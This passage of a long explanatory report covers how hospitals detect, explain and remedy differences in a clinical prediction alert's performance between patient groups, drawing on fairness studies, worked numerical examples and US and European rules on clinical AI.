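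Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with survey data on about 15,000 American adults. At the 1.5% threshold for diabetes screening, using a model that does take race into account, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. Among people without diabetes, the figures are 79% and 67%, a 12-point gap in false alarm rates. To screen equal shares of the two groups, doctors could raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans. Some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a test, and some White Americans at low risk would have one they didn't need.

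Corbett-Davies and Goel show that requiring equal error rates can reward developers for making a group's predictions less informative, although Hardt and colleagues had hoped it would push them to collect better data on the group with worse predictions. In the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel made black defendants' risk scores progressively less informative by merging people at low and high risk. The false alarm rates of black and white defendants became equal only when the AUROC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

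The obvious objection is that correct risk scores do not help the patients who are missed. In the constructed example, 44 patients in group 2 deteriorate without a flag, compared with 18 in group 1. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, a 2021 study, defines bias as a difference in performance between groups, whatever its cause, and points out that patients wrongly declared healthy go without treatment when they most need it.

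The threshold may also be the problem. Whoever chose 20% may have relied on figures dominated by the larger group, and a threshold of 15% would have reversed the gap. The argument for a single threshold assumes that a missed case does equal harm in both groups and that treatment helps both equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that unequal harms or limited resources can justify departing from it.

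The gap may instead come from the model's inputs. Suppose a blood test could divide the 200 patients with a 15% risk into 60 with a risk of 45% and 140 with a risk of about 2%. The hospital would flag the 60, catch 27 more deteriorations and raise group 2's sensitivity from 48% to 80% without changing the threshold. The model would be calibrated both with and without the test, so checking calibration would not have revealed the missing input. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn about this problem. A bank that judged applicants only by their neighbourhood could have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people in poor areas.

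The case against equal error rates therefore seems right that a gap doesn't prove the model treats one group worse, but it gives no reason to be satisfied with 48% for group 2. It may be better to compare that figure with the best that anyone could achieve for group 2. *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups* (2026) describes a recent shift among researchers from minimising the gap to getting the best performance within each group. By that standard, group 2's shortfall is the 32 points between 48% and 80%, regardless of group 1's figure.

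### A dispute about chest X-rays

The 2021 study of underdiagnosis led to a dispute of this kind. Its models wrongly cleared X-rays more often for patients from groups that have historically had worse care, and it concluded that the models systematically underdiagnosed those patients. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the groups also differed in age and in how much disease they had. In CheXpert, one of the datasets, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 were clear, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. A single threshold was bound to give such groups different error rates.

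Whoever has to fix a gap between groups needs to know its cause, although Bernhardt and colleagues concede that the cause may not matter to a patient whose disease goes unnoticed. They argue that adjusting thresholds or reweighting the training data can correct for differences in age or disease, but that if doctors have mislabelled one group's X-rays, the remedy is to relabel them.

The same research group then tested the explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). They trained similar models on CheXpert and on a second dataset, MIMIC-CXR, and set each model's threshold so that it wrongly cleared 20% of all abnormal X-rays. They then randomly resampled the test X-rays so that the racial groups were equal in size and matched on age and disease prevalence.

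| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared, CheXpert, original | 20% | 23% |
| – after matching | 20% | 20% |
| Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared, MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 25% |
| – after matching | 20% | 21% |
| Sensitivity for fluid around the lungs, CheXpert, original | 77% | 71% |
| – after matching | 78% | 72% |

Matching removed most or all of the gap in wrongly cleared X-rays. It did not narrow the gap in detecting fluid around the lungs, so that gap needs another explanation. After matching, the false alarm rate for fluid was also lower for Black patients (18% against 21%), as it would be if the model were applying a stricter threshold to them. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found a related pattern in a newer kind of model. In groups where that model wrongly cleared abnormal X-rays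 more often, it tended to mark healthy X-rays as abnormal less often.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the dataset used to train the other. The gaps stayed much the same, which suggests that they came more from the patients in the test data than from what the models had learned. This evidence is not conclusive, because both datasets could share a flaw that both models learned.

### Causal diagrams

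Matching requires deciding what to match on. Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out which comparison can explain a gap. Each diagram has points for the model's inputs, the outcome and the patient's group, with arrows from causes to effects. The inputs may cause the outcome, as smoking and high blood pressure can cause a heart attack, or the outcome may cause the inputs, as pneumonia can cause a shadow on an X-ray. The diagrams connect the group to the inputs or the outcome through something unrecorded that differs between groups, such as living conditions, rather than treating group membership itself as a cause.

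This gives four basic patterns:

- Covariate shift: the groups have different inputs, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk. One group may be older, with age carrying the same risk in both.
- Outcome shift: the groups have similar inputs, but the same inputs imply a different risk.
- Label shift: the condition is more common in one group but looks the same in both.
- Presentation shift: the condition is equally common in both groups but looks different.

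Real groups will often differ in both ways. In the diabetes example, people of the same age and body mass index have different risks depending on their group, and the groups may well differ in age and body mass index too.

In all four patterns, the groups tend to have different mixes of scores and outcomes, so even the best possible model will rarely perform equally well for both. Pfohl and colleagues therefore ask what a hospital would have to hold constant to make the gap disappear. The answer depends on whether the model uses the patient's group as an input.

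| Pattern | Model that does not use the group | Best possible model that uses the group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs | Inputs or score |
| Label shift | Outcome | Score |
| Outcome or presentation shift, or a mixture | None of the three is enough | Score |

(With covariate shift, holding the score constant also works for a model that does not use the group, if it is the best possible one.)

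Comparing sensitivity between groups already holds the outcome constant, because sensitivity is calculated only from patients who deteriorated. Under pure label shift, where the groups differ only in how common deterioration is, a model that doesn't use the patient's group would therefore have equal sensitivity in both. The example hospital's alert has different sensitivity in the two groups, so the higher rate of deterioration in group B can't explain the gap by itself. Either group B's deteriorations look different in the data, or the alert uses or infers the patient's group.

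When holding the score constant explains the gap, patients with the same score have the same risk in both groups, and the gap comes from differences in how each group's scores are distributed. This happens in the constructed example with sensitivities of 69% and 48%.

### Computing the weighted comparison

Pfohl and colleagues hold a variable constant by reweighting the whole population to match the group in question on that variable, then recalculating the performance measure. Suppose the example alert is bad at spotting deterioration in people with chronic lung disease, whose breathing and oxygen readings are abnormal even when they are stable. These patients make up 40% of group B but only 19% of the whole hospital population.

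| | Chronic lung disease | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3,800 | 16,200 |
| – deteriorate | 400 | 660 |
| – deteriorate and flagged | 236 | 588 |
| Group B patients | 800 | 1,200 |
| – deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| – deteriorate and flagged | 56 | 48 |

Each patient's weight is the probability that somebody with the same characteristics belongs to group B. That is 800/3,800, or 0.21, for patients with lung disease and 1,200/16,200, or 0.074, for everyone else. The weighted counts for the whole hospital are

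deteriorations: 400 × 0.21 + 660 × 0.074 = 133

flagged deteriorations: 236 × 0.21 + 588 × 0.074 = 93

and the weighted sensitivity is 93/133, or 70%. This is roughly what the alert would achieve across the hospital if lung disease were as common everywhere as it is in group B. The unweighted figure is 78% and group B's own figure is 65%, so lung disease accounts for about 8 of the 13 points between them. The other 5 points could be chance, which can easily move a sensitivity based on 160 deteriorations by 7 points either way.

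With more characteristics, such as age, diagnoses and blood results, nobody can fill in such a table by hand, so the analyst trains a second model to estimate the probability that a patient belongs to group B and uses that probability as the weight. The analyst gives this model only the alert's score to hold the score constant, or only whether the patient deteriorated to hold the outcome constant.

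Reweighting only group A to resemble group B, instead of reweighting the whole hospital, makes the comparison cleaner because the whole hospital includes group B. In the example, this gives 71% and leaves 6 points unexplained. But when a kind of patient is common in group B and very rare in group A, a few group A patients get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable. Pfohl and colleagues avoid this because their weights can't exceed 1. They build on the method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which deals with the problem by comparing the groups only on kinds of patients that both contain.

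On simulated data for each pattern, the method's results generally matched the table of what explains a gap. The method was also tested on Californian census data, where the true pattern was unknown. When a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in inputs explained much of the gap between racial groups. When it predicted who had public health insurance, differences in inputs generally didn't explain much of the gap, and adding race as an input improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that the same inputs meant different things for different groups in the insurance task.

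Several causes may act at once, and how much each contributes can depend on the order in which the analyst considers them. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, average each cause's contribution over the possible orders, using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Suppose illness mix alone would produce a gap of 8 points, poorer data alone 5, and the two together 15. Illness mix adds 8 points if it comes first and 10 (15 minus 5) if it comes second, so its share is 9. Poorer data adds 5 or 7, so its share is 6.

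### What the weighting cannot separate

The weighted comparison attributes part of group B's shortfall to lung disease. But the alert catches only 59% of deteriorations in patients with lung disease, compared with 89% in everyone else. Perhaps nobody could do better, because deterioration is hard to see in people whose readings are always poor, or perhaps the developer trained the alert on very few such patients. The weighted figure would be 70% in either case. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a poorly fitted model from a difference in case mix, and that even a very poor model can pass the test.

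Holding the score constant has a similar weakness. In the constructed example, doing so would explain the whole gap, even though one blood test could have raised group 2's sensitivity to 80%.

The method also fails when the inputs nearly reveal which group a patient belongs to. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained models to predict patients' sex from medical images. The AUROC was 0.98 or more for chest X-rays but only 0.64 for photographs of the retina. With chest X-rays, almost every woman would get a weight near 1 and almost every man a weight near 0. The weighted population would then consist almost entirely of women, so comparing women with it would show almost no gap, however badly the clinical model performed for them. Leaving the patient's group out of an image model's inputs does little to hide it, since the model can often infer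 it from the image.

A gap may be unacceptable even when it has been correctly explained. Jones and Glocker give the example of inconsistent referral policies, under which patients in some places have an ultrasound scan at a later stage of disease than patients elsewhere. Comparing patients at the same stage of disease might make a gap between the places disappear, but some patients would still be referred late. They argue that every method of measuring bias depends on assumptions about cause and effect and on an ethical judgement about which differences between groups are acceptable.

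### Patients who never reach the hospital

All of these comparisons cover only patients who are in the data. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a 2022 review, notes that people referred to a hospital can differ from those in a population study, for example in how common a disease is, and that test data have to match the people the tool is for.

Suppose the example hospital wants to use its alert to monitor patients at home. Each year, another 60 people in group B deteriorate without reaching the hospital, because they have no transport or fear the bill. If the alert would have flagged 18 of them, its sensitivity across all of group B's deteriorations would be (104 + 18)/(160 + 60), or 55%. If it would have flagged 54, the sensitivity would be 72%. The hospital's records are identical in both cases and give a sensitivity of 65%. That figure is correct for inpatients, but it doesn't establish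 how well the alert would work at home.

Selection can also distort the risk scores themselves. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data include 80% of people who don't have the event in either group, but only 50% of those who have it in one group and 25% in the other. Take 100 people from each group with a true risk of 20%:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the event | 20 | 20 |
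| – in the data | 10 | 5 |
| People who do not have the event | 80 | 80 |
| – in the data | 64 | 64 |
| Risk according to the data | 14% | 7% |

A model that could tell the groups apart and fit these data perfectly would give people with the same true risk a score of 14% in one group and 7% in the other. A threshold of 10% would flag only those in the first group. A calibration check on the same data would find no error in either group, because the scores match the recorded rates.

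Even when some patients never reach the hospital, the best possible model still gives correct risks for them if, among people with the same inputs, those who reach the hospital are as likely to have the event as those who don't. For example, if younger people stay away more often and the model uses age, its risks can still be correct for the young people missing from its data. Its risks will be wrong if people stay away, or die at home, for reasons that are related to the outcome but not captured by the inputs.

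A hospital can't use its own records to check which of these is true, because the records leave out people it would need to compare. It needs outside information, such as death registrations, ambulance records or a survey of people who didn't seek care. Otherwise, it has to state an assumption about who is missing and calculate how much the answer depends on it.

### Checks for an investigator

The order below puts the cheaper checks first. An investigator who finds a clear cause early should still look for others.

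1. Read the charts of the patients the alert missed. Group B has 56 a year, which takes about 19 hours at 20 minutes each. A similar number from group A will help show whether group B's missed patients have something distinctive in common, such as a diagnosis or a lack of recent blood tests.

2. Check calibration in each group, especially near the threshold. If patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate more often in group B than in group A, differences in how risk is spread can't be the whole explanation. The model may fit group B poorly, or the same signs may mean something different there.

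3. If the score is calibrated in both groups, calculate the sensitivity it implies by adding up the predicted risks. When the implied gap matches the observed one, the gap comes from the spread of risk and the position of the threshold. Repeat the calculation at nearby thresholds to see whether the gap shrinks or reverses.

4. Run the weighted comparison, holding constant the patients' ages, diagnoses and severity of illness on admission. Report the remaining gap with its range of uncertainty, and list what was held constant, so that clinicians can object if one of those differences is itself a result of worse care.

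5. Look for a smaller clinical group behind the gap, as lung disease is in the example. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found that groups of medical images picked out by software had significantly larger performance gaps than the usual demographic groups.

6. Try to beat the model in group B, and test every attempt on new patients. If adding the patient's group as an input helps, the same signs probably mean different things in the two groups. If training on more group B patients helps, the original fit was poor, and if a new measurement helps, the inputs were inadequate. A hospital that can't alter a vendor's alert can still build a rival model for comparison. If nothing helps, the gap may be unavoidable with the data available, though a failed attempt is weak evidence when group B has few patients.

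7. Find out who is missing. Compare group B's share of admissions with its share of the local population and of deaths outside hospital. A large mismatch doesn't prove selection bias, since the groups may differ in age or health, but it tells the investigator where to look for outside data.

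## Responding to a gap

When a monitor raises an alarm, the hospital first has to decide whether to keep the tool on while someone looks for the cause. It chooses a remedy later, because the right one depends on what they find.

### Who acts on an alarm

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes how Duke Health, in North Carolina, handles AI problems through the system its staff already use to report patient safety incidents. The report form includes a marker for incidents that involve AI. When an incident is marked, an AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review, along with the clinical owner and model owner who are accountable for the tool. The reviewer records the severity, the root cause, the planned remedy and the potential for harm, even if no harm occurred. The owners carry out the remedy, and serious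 events go to the leaders of AI governance.

This review suits events that somebody noticed. Staff seldom notice a gap in sensitivity, because a nurse can report a wrong flag but not one that never appeared. The monitor's alarms therefore need to go to the same review. At Duke, fairness concerns that are not safety events go into a separate repository with usability and workflow problems. But Joyce and colleagues also argue that hospitals should treat algorithmic bias as a patient safety risk, and by that standard a rise in missed deteriorations belongs with the safety events.

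Some organisations share responsibility for each model between a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional, according to IHI. The IT check should probably come first, because a broken data feed from one ward could open a gap overnight, and IT staff may be able to repair it within hours. At Stanford, Keyes and colleagues monitor "system integrity" separately from the model's performance. This covers running errors and side effects of changes to other hospital software.

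Duke's dashboards sort events into categories such as harm, mitigated harm and near miss. To judge a gap in the same way, the hospital has to estimate how many patients it affects. In the example hospital's second year, the alert misses 18 more of group B's deteriorations than before, or about one every three weeks. If prompt treatment would have prevented a third of those, the drift harms six patients a year.

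### Whether to pause the tool

Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to plan before launch how they would pause each tool and what staff would do instead. A pause can do substantial harm. We again assume that staff prevent a third of the deteriorations the example alert catches in group A and a tenth of those it catches in group B. A three-month pause would then lead to about 60 extra deteriorations in group A and two or three in group B. The gap in sensitivity would disappear because the alert would flag nobody, but both groups would be worse off.

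A pause makes more sense if the tool is doing harm. Its flags might lead to risky treatment, or nurses might take the absence of a flag as reassurance. Group B's patients could then be safer without the alert. A hospital can sometimes deal with this while leaving the alert on, by warning staff about the missed cases and having nurses calculate a standard early warning score by hand, if they have time.

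### Recalibration and group thresholds

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* reviewed 35 studies of methods for reducing bias, none of which tested its method in real clinical use. Although 86% of the studies reported that their method worked, each set its own criteria for success. The review does not cover work after November 2022.

An analyst can recalibrate the score for group B when the investigation has shown that it understates the group's risk. The analyst compares recent scores with outcomes in that group and fits a curve that converts each old score into the observed risk. Isotonic regression, a common method, allows any curve that never slopes downwards. If group B patients with a score of 15% deteriorate 20% of the time, their new score is 20%. The model gets no better at ranking group B's patients by risk, because their order stays the same except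 for ties, but an alert with a threshold of 20% will now flag these patients.

Lowering group B's threshold has the same effect on flags as raising its scores, and a hospital may be able to do it without the vendor's help. The table shows what happens if the example hospital lowers the threshold until the alert catches 80% of group B's deteriorations. It assumes that scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for patients who deteriorate and one for patients who don't.

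| Group B, per year | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations caught | 104 | 128 |
| Deteriorations missed | 56 | 32 |
| False alarms | 184 | 376 |
| Sensitivity | 65% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 36% | 25% |

The alert catches 24 more deteriorations and raises 192 more false alarms, or eight for each extra catch. This ratio rises as the threshold falls, from about five false alarms for the first extra catch to about 12 for the last.

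On the same assumption, the alert already raises about 12 false alarms per catch among group A patients just above the threshold. It currently flags group A patients at a true risk of about 8% and group B patients at about 16%. The lower threshold would bring group B to about 8% too, so patients at equal risk would be treated equally. A real hospital can check this by counting how many patients just below the threshold deteriorate in each group.

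The extra flags could still overwhelm staff. Group B's flags rise by 75%, and if one ward treats most of the group, its nurses get most of the increase. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends setting an alert budget in advance, such as a maximum number of alerts per clinician per shift. If alerts keep rising without a matching rise in clinical action, the hospital should retune the tool, redesign the workflow or consider withdrawing the tool.

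Software can also choose group thresholds automatically. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested one such tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations that included lending, criminal justice and healthcare. When the tool was set to equalize flag rates between groups (demographic parity), the result depended on the starting gap in those rates. Nine of the 14 models with a gap above 20 percentage points improved, but three of the four with a gap below 5 points got worse.

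Many of the failures came from small groups or from the choice of data. One criminal justice test set contained a single Native American defendant, whose result alone could determine the size of the gap. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, 13 of the 14 models improved. The remaining model improved once Narla chose its thresholds using data from people it had not been trained on.

The healthcare evaluation, which used survey data on 15,830 Americans, shows how much that choice can matter. One model's gap by race rose from 9 points to 25 when thresholds were chosen using its training data, but fell to 4 when they were chosen using data from other people. The other two models' gaps fell from 7 and 9 points to about 1. Accuracy dropped by 7 to 13 points across the three models, partly because the tool optimised a different kind of accuracy from the original models.

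ThresholdOptimizer also picks between thresholds partly at random, and Narla's results varied between identical runs until the code fixed the random seed. A hospital would find it hard to explain to a patient that a missing flag resulted from a random draw.

### Closing a gap by making care worse

A gap between groups can shrink without anyone being better off, so a ratio close to 1 doesn't show on its own that a fix worked. In one of Narla's lending models, the poorest borrowers were 2.8 times as likely as the richest to get a prediction of default. The tool brought the ratio close to 1 by raising the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% at every income level, although only 20% defaulted.

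Lowering group A's sensitivity to match group B's would also close the example hospital's gap without helping anyone.

If nurses don't have time to answer more than the current 2,718 flags a year, the 216 extra flags for group B have to replace flags in group A. With the same bell curves, group A's sensitivity would fall from 80% to 78%, so the alert would miss about 18 more deteriorations there while catching 24 more in group B. Some patients in group A would be worse off, but the flags would go to patients at higher risk, and the alert would catch more deteriorations overall.

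### Using race in a decision rule

If group B is a racial group, separate thresholds mean that two patients with the same score can get different care because of their race. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in healthcare by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Opponents of separate thresholds can argue that they are discriminatory, and supporters can reply that a single threshold also discriminates if it misses more illness in one group. A hospital would need legal advice before choosing either approach.

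Recent practice has mostly moved away from using race. Older equations for estimating kidney function from a blood test raised the result for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier and could delay specialist care or a transplant. The Veterans Health Administration helped lead the campaign to remove this adjustment and required the race-free equation in all its hospitals, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*. *Improving patient outcomes*, by Morse, Goldsack and Heavener, describes health systems in New York City also removing race adjustments from their algorithms.

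But leaving race out does not guarantee equal performance. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration found racial bias in two predictive models that did not use race: STORM, which concerns the risks of opioid treatment, and CAN, which estimates the risk of hospital admission or death. The diabetes model from Corbett-Davies and colleagues underestimated Asian Americans' risk when it left out race.

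The kidney adjustment could keep Black patients from care, while adding race to the diabetes model would bring more Asian patients in for testing. That seems a good reason to judge each use of race by its effects. One can still object that race is usually a proxy for something else, such as poverty or poor access to doctors, and a bad proxy for many individuals. Hospital records of race are also often wrong or blank, and somebody has to decide which threshold applies to a patient with no recorded race.

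Basing the threshold on a clinical characteristic may work better than basing it on race. In the example hospital, the alert catches only 59% of deteriorations in patients with chronic lung disease, who are more common in group B. Suppose a lower threshold for everyone with lung disease raised this to 80% in both groups. The alert would catch 60 more deteriorations in group A and 24 more in group B, the same gain for group B as from a separate threshold for that group. Overall sensitivity would reach 87% in group A and 80% in group B. There would also be more false alarms among the 3,400 patients with lung disease who don't deteriorate. Because a 7-point gap would remain, a committee that looked only at the gap would prefer the race-specific threshold, even though the lung disease threshold would help more patients.

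### Retraining on more or different data

If a model fits group B poorly because it learned from few group B patients, the obvious remedy is to add data from more of them. Hospitals usually have to get that data from elsewhere, where patients may differ. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested the effect of adding outside data, using intensive care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group at the first hospital.

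The results were erratic. At one hospital, extra data from any source improved accuracy for Black and White patients but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "other". Choosing the source with the largest share of the target group or the most similar patients did not reliably help. Tan and colleagues also tried recalibrating the models afterwards. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

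| Added data | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best source | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| – with recalibration | +3.4 | +2.8 | +8.7 |
| Worst source | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| – with recalibration | −5.9 | +1.2 | −13.0 |

The paper recommends combining the two methods and reports that this improves worst-case results, but its table shows that improvement only for White patients. This is probably because the recalibration pooled 200 patients from all groups, so the curve mostly fitted the majority group. Routine updates in the veterans' surgical study had a similar weakness.

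Chance probably explains some of the swings. Each test used only 400 patients. At the hospital where "other" patients did worse, they made up 5% of the total, or about 20 people per test. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare events, since a model that never flags anyone can score well. The study is still a good reason to test added data on each group before using it.

Retraining can also change predictions for individuals while the averages improve. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of updating a model that predicted which weeks would bring more than three prolonged episodes of very high blood sugar. The study used data from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes, divided into six batches of patients by date. The gaps below are differences in sensitivity, in percentage points.

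| Training data | AUROC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by caregiver's education | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch only (no updates) | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of earlier batches | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All earlier batches | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

All four versions of the model predicted rather poorly, but retraining on all the earlier data, or a random sample of it, gave better predictions and smaller gaps than never updating. Bilionis and colleagues write that training on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps, but in their table it produced the smallest gap by sex.

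Up to 7% of predictions flipped from one update to the next. Among children from lower-income households, 5.4% had more than a fifth of their predictions flip, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households. In the example hospital, a retrained alert might reach 80% sensitivity in group B by catching 34 deteriorations the old version missed, while missing ten the old version caught. The net gain is 24, but staff should know about the ten cases before the switch, especially if they share a diagnosis.

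### Changing the label, the inputs or the workflow

When a model was trained to predict the wrong outcome, changing its threshold won't help much. Clinicians have to agree on a better outcome, and analysts then relabel past patients, retrain the model and choose a new threshold. In the best-known example, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with an index of cost and health. The hospital should also score the old model against the new label, or it can't tell how much of any improvement came from the new model.

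A new input, such as an extra blood test, can help if the current data don't show deterioration clearly in group B. Staff have to collect it equally often in both groups, because missing results could create another gap.

Sometimes the response to flags is a larger problem than the model. At the prevention rates assumed above, faster responses to group B's flags would help the group far more than a better model would.

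| Change | Deteriorations prevented in group B per year |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Sensitivity rises to 80% | 13 |
| Staff respond as effectively as in group A | 35 |
| Both | 43 |

UC Davis Health, in California, chose to change the workflow. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the health system's review of a model that estimates the risk of an emergency visit or unplanned hospital stay within 12 months. Care managers consider contacting patients with a score of 60 or more. In data on 114,311 people, Black and Hispanic patients went into hospital more often than White patients with the same score. Yet at the threshold of 60, the model caught 51% of hospitalisations among Black patients, 39% among White patients, 35% among Hispanic patients and 30% among Asian American and Pacific Islander patients. Lowering the threshold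 for Black patients would have compensated for their understated risk but widened the gap in sensitivity.

The team kept the threshold, which it had chosen to match the number of outreach staff. Some patients had said that other demands made it hard to answer the phone, so staff began calling several times, at different points in the month. Outreach workers had training on how racism and disadvantage affect patients' trust, and other staff had training on collecting data from patients with conditions that affect memory.

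These are sensible and fairly cheap changes, but Gupta and colleagues report no before-and-after figures for outreach, enrolment or hospital stays. BE-FAIR therefore shows that a health system can carry out such a review, but not that the review narrowed any gap in care. The analysis also left out 22% of patients because of missing data, although the team found no substantive differences between them and the rest.

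### Withdrawing the tool

Withdrawing a tool is the right choice if no remedy brings a group up to the hospital's minimum and patients would do at least as well with the care that would replace the tool. The kidney equation was comparatively easy to replace because doctors could switch to a race-free version immediately.

A hospital can also withdraw a model for only some patients. Bilionis and colleagues tested a model that gave no prediction for patients unlike those in its training data, leaving the decision to a clinician. Among lower-income children, 8.4% had no prediction in more than a tenth of weeks, compared with 5.3% of higher-income children, so lower-income children were more likely to lose the tool's help.

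### Checking that a remedy worked

A hospital will usually judge a remedy with the same monitor that detected the gap, which can make a useless remedy look successful. Chance typically moves the example hospital's measured quarterly gap by 8 points. If the true gap is 15 points and the hospital acts after a quarter in which it measured 27, the next measurement will probably be lower even if nobody changes anything.

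A good remedy can also look like a failure. Suppose staff start responding to group B's flags as effectively as to group A's:

| Group B, per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged deteriorations that still happen | 94 | 69 |
| Missed deteriorations | 56 | 56 |
| All recorded deteriorations | 150 | 125 |
| Measured sensitivity | 63% | 55% |

Measured sensitivity falls by 8 points because staff prevented 25 deteriorations. Better testing can also lower measured sensitivity. If half of the group B cases the AI missed had gone undiagnosed and doctors began diagnosing them all, measured sensitivity would drop from 79% to the true 65%.

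Counting the deteriorations themselves and timing how quickly staff respond to flags are therefore better ways to evaluate a change in workflow. Response times give a result sooner, because each of group B's 288 flags provides a measurement. Two yearly counts of deteriorations typically differ by about 17 by chance alone, so a fall of 25 in one year would not be conclusive.

Before switching to a new model or threshold, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same patients and show staff only the old version's flags. Changes in the mix of patients then can't explain any difference between the two versions. Duke's approval process includes a silent stage like this, followed by a small release to some users and a comparison with existing practice. Choosing the wards for the small release at random would also guard against mistaking a chance improvement for a real one.

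Clinicians should then read the charts of patients flagged by only one of the two versions. Lowering group B's threshold adds 216 flagged patients a year, which would take 72 hours to review at 20 minutes each. If half of the patients the old version missed were never diagnosed, recorded diagnoses would confirm only about 12 of the 24 extra cases caught, and clinicians might find the others in the charts.

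Without such a comparison, the hospital has to wait for more data. With three months of group B's data from before the change and three months from after, the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity is about plus or minus 19 points, too wide to confirm a 15-point improvement. With a year of data on each side, the interval is about plus or minus 10 points.

The new version should also meet a fixed standard before its results become the baseline. Narla ran a CUSUM on 21 corrected models, with an allowed gap of 10 points, and it flagged nine of them almost immediately because the correction had never brought their gaps within that limit. A monitor that used each model's new gap as the baseline would have missed all nine.

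Bilionis and colleagues tested each update both on a fixed set of patients and on the next batch to arrive. A fixed set shows whether the model has changed, and new patients show how well it works now. But if the labels are biased, both tests can be wrong in the same way. The label checks described earlier apply here too. Clinicians should also re-label charts from before and after the change, shuffled together with the dates hidden.

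## What regulators require and what hospitals do

The example hospital can find out that its alert catches only 65% of deteriorations in group B, but the company that sold the alert can't unless the hospital sends it the outcomes. Vendors have the model, the training data and the results of their own tests. Hospitals have the scores, the outcomes and, as far as privacy law and their records allow, the patients' race, age and sex. Regulators have very little of this. They see what a vendor submits before it sells a product, and afterwards mostly reports of harm.

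None of the main American, European or British rules on clinical AI clearly requires anyone to report error rates by patient group while a system is in use. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Rules | Who has the duty | Results by patient group once the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device rules | Mainly the vendor | No general requirement |
| US nondiscrimination rule (section 1557) | Hospital | Suggested as one option |
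| US health IT certification | Vendor | Vendor discloses how it monitors fairness, until 28 December 2026 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Vendor | No specific requirement |
| EU AI Act | Vendor, with some duties for the hospital | Not mentioned in the monitoring duty, though vendors must document accuracy for specific groups |
| Surveillance rules in Great Britain | Vendor | No specific requirement |

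### Medical device rules in the United States

After a device goes on sale, the FDA depends heavily on reports. A manufacturer must tell the agency when its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries.

This works when an infusion pump delivers the wrong dose, but not when a model's sensitivity differs between patient groups, because that difference appears only in aggregate data and nobody has an obvious reason to report it.

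FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, comes closer to addressing monitoring for fairness. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the draft covers how vendors should describe their plans for monitoring performance after sale and how they should deal with bias throughout a product's life. It also recommends giving test results for relevant patient subgroups before sale. But FDA guidance isn't binding even when final, and FDA has put the final version of this one on its B-list, for guidance it intends to publish as resources permit.

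Meanwhile, the FDA has asked for advice in two documents, neither of which creates a duty. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes one, a request for comments on AI devices already in use. The other, issued in August 2026, is a discussion paper on generative AI devices that includes monitoring after sale among its topics (FDA, 2026).

Device rules also affect how quickly a vendor can fix a gap, because changing an authorised device can require a new submission. A vendor can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, in which FDA agrees to certain changes in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change consistent with the plan needs no further application if the device remains safe and effective. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises vendors to specify and validate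 the changes up front, then make them exactly as planned. A vendor could presumably commit in its plan to retrain the model whenever sensitivity in a large patient group falls below a set level.

### The nondiscrimination rule

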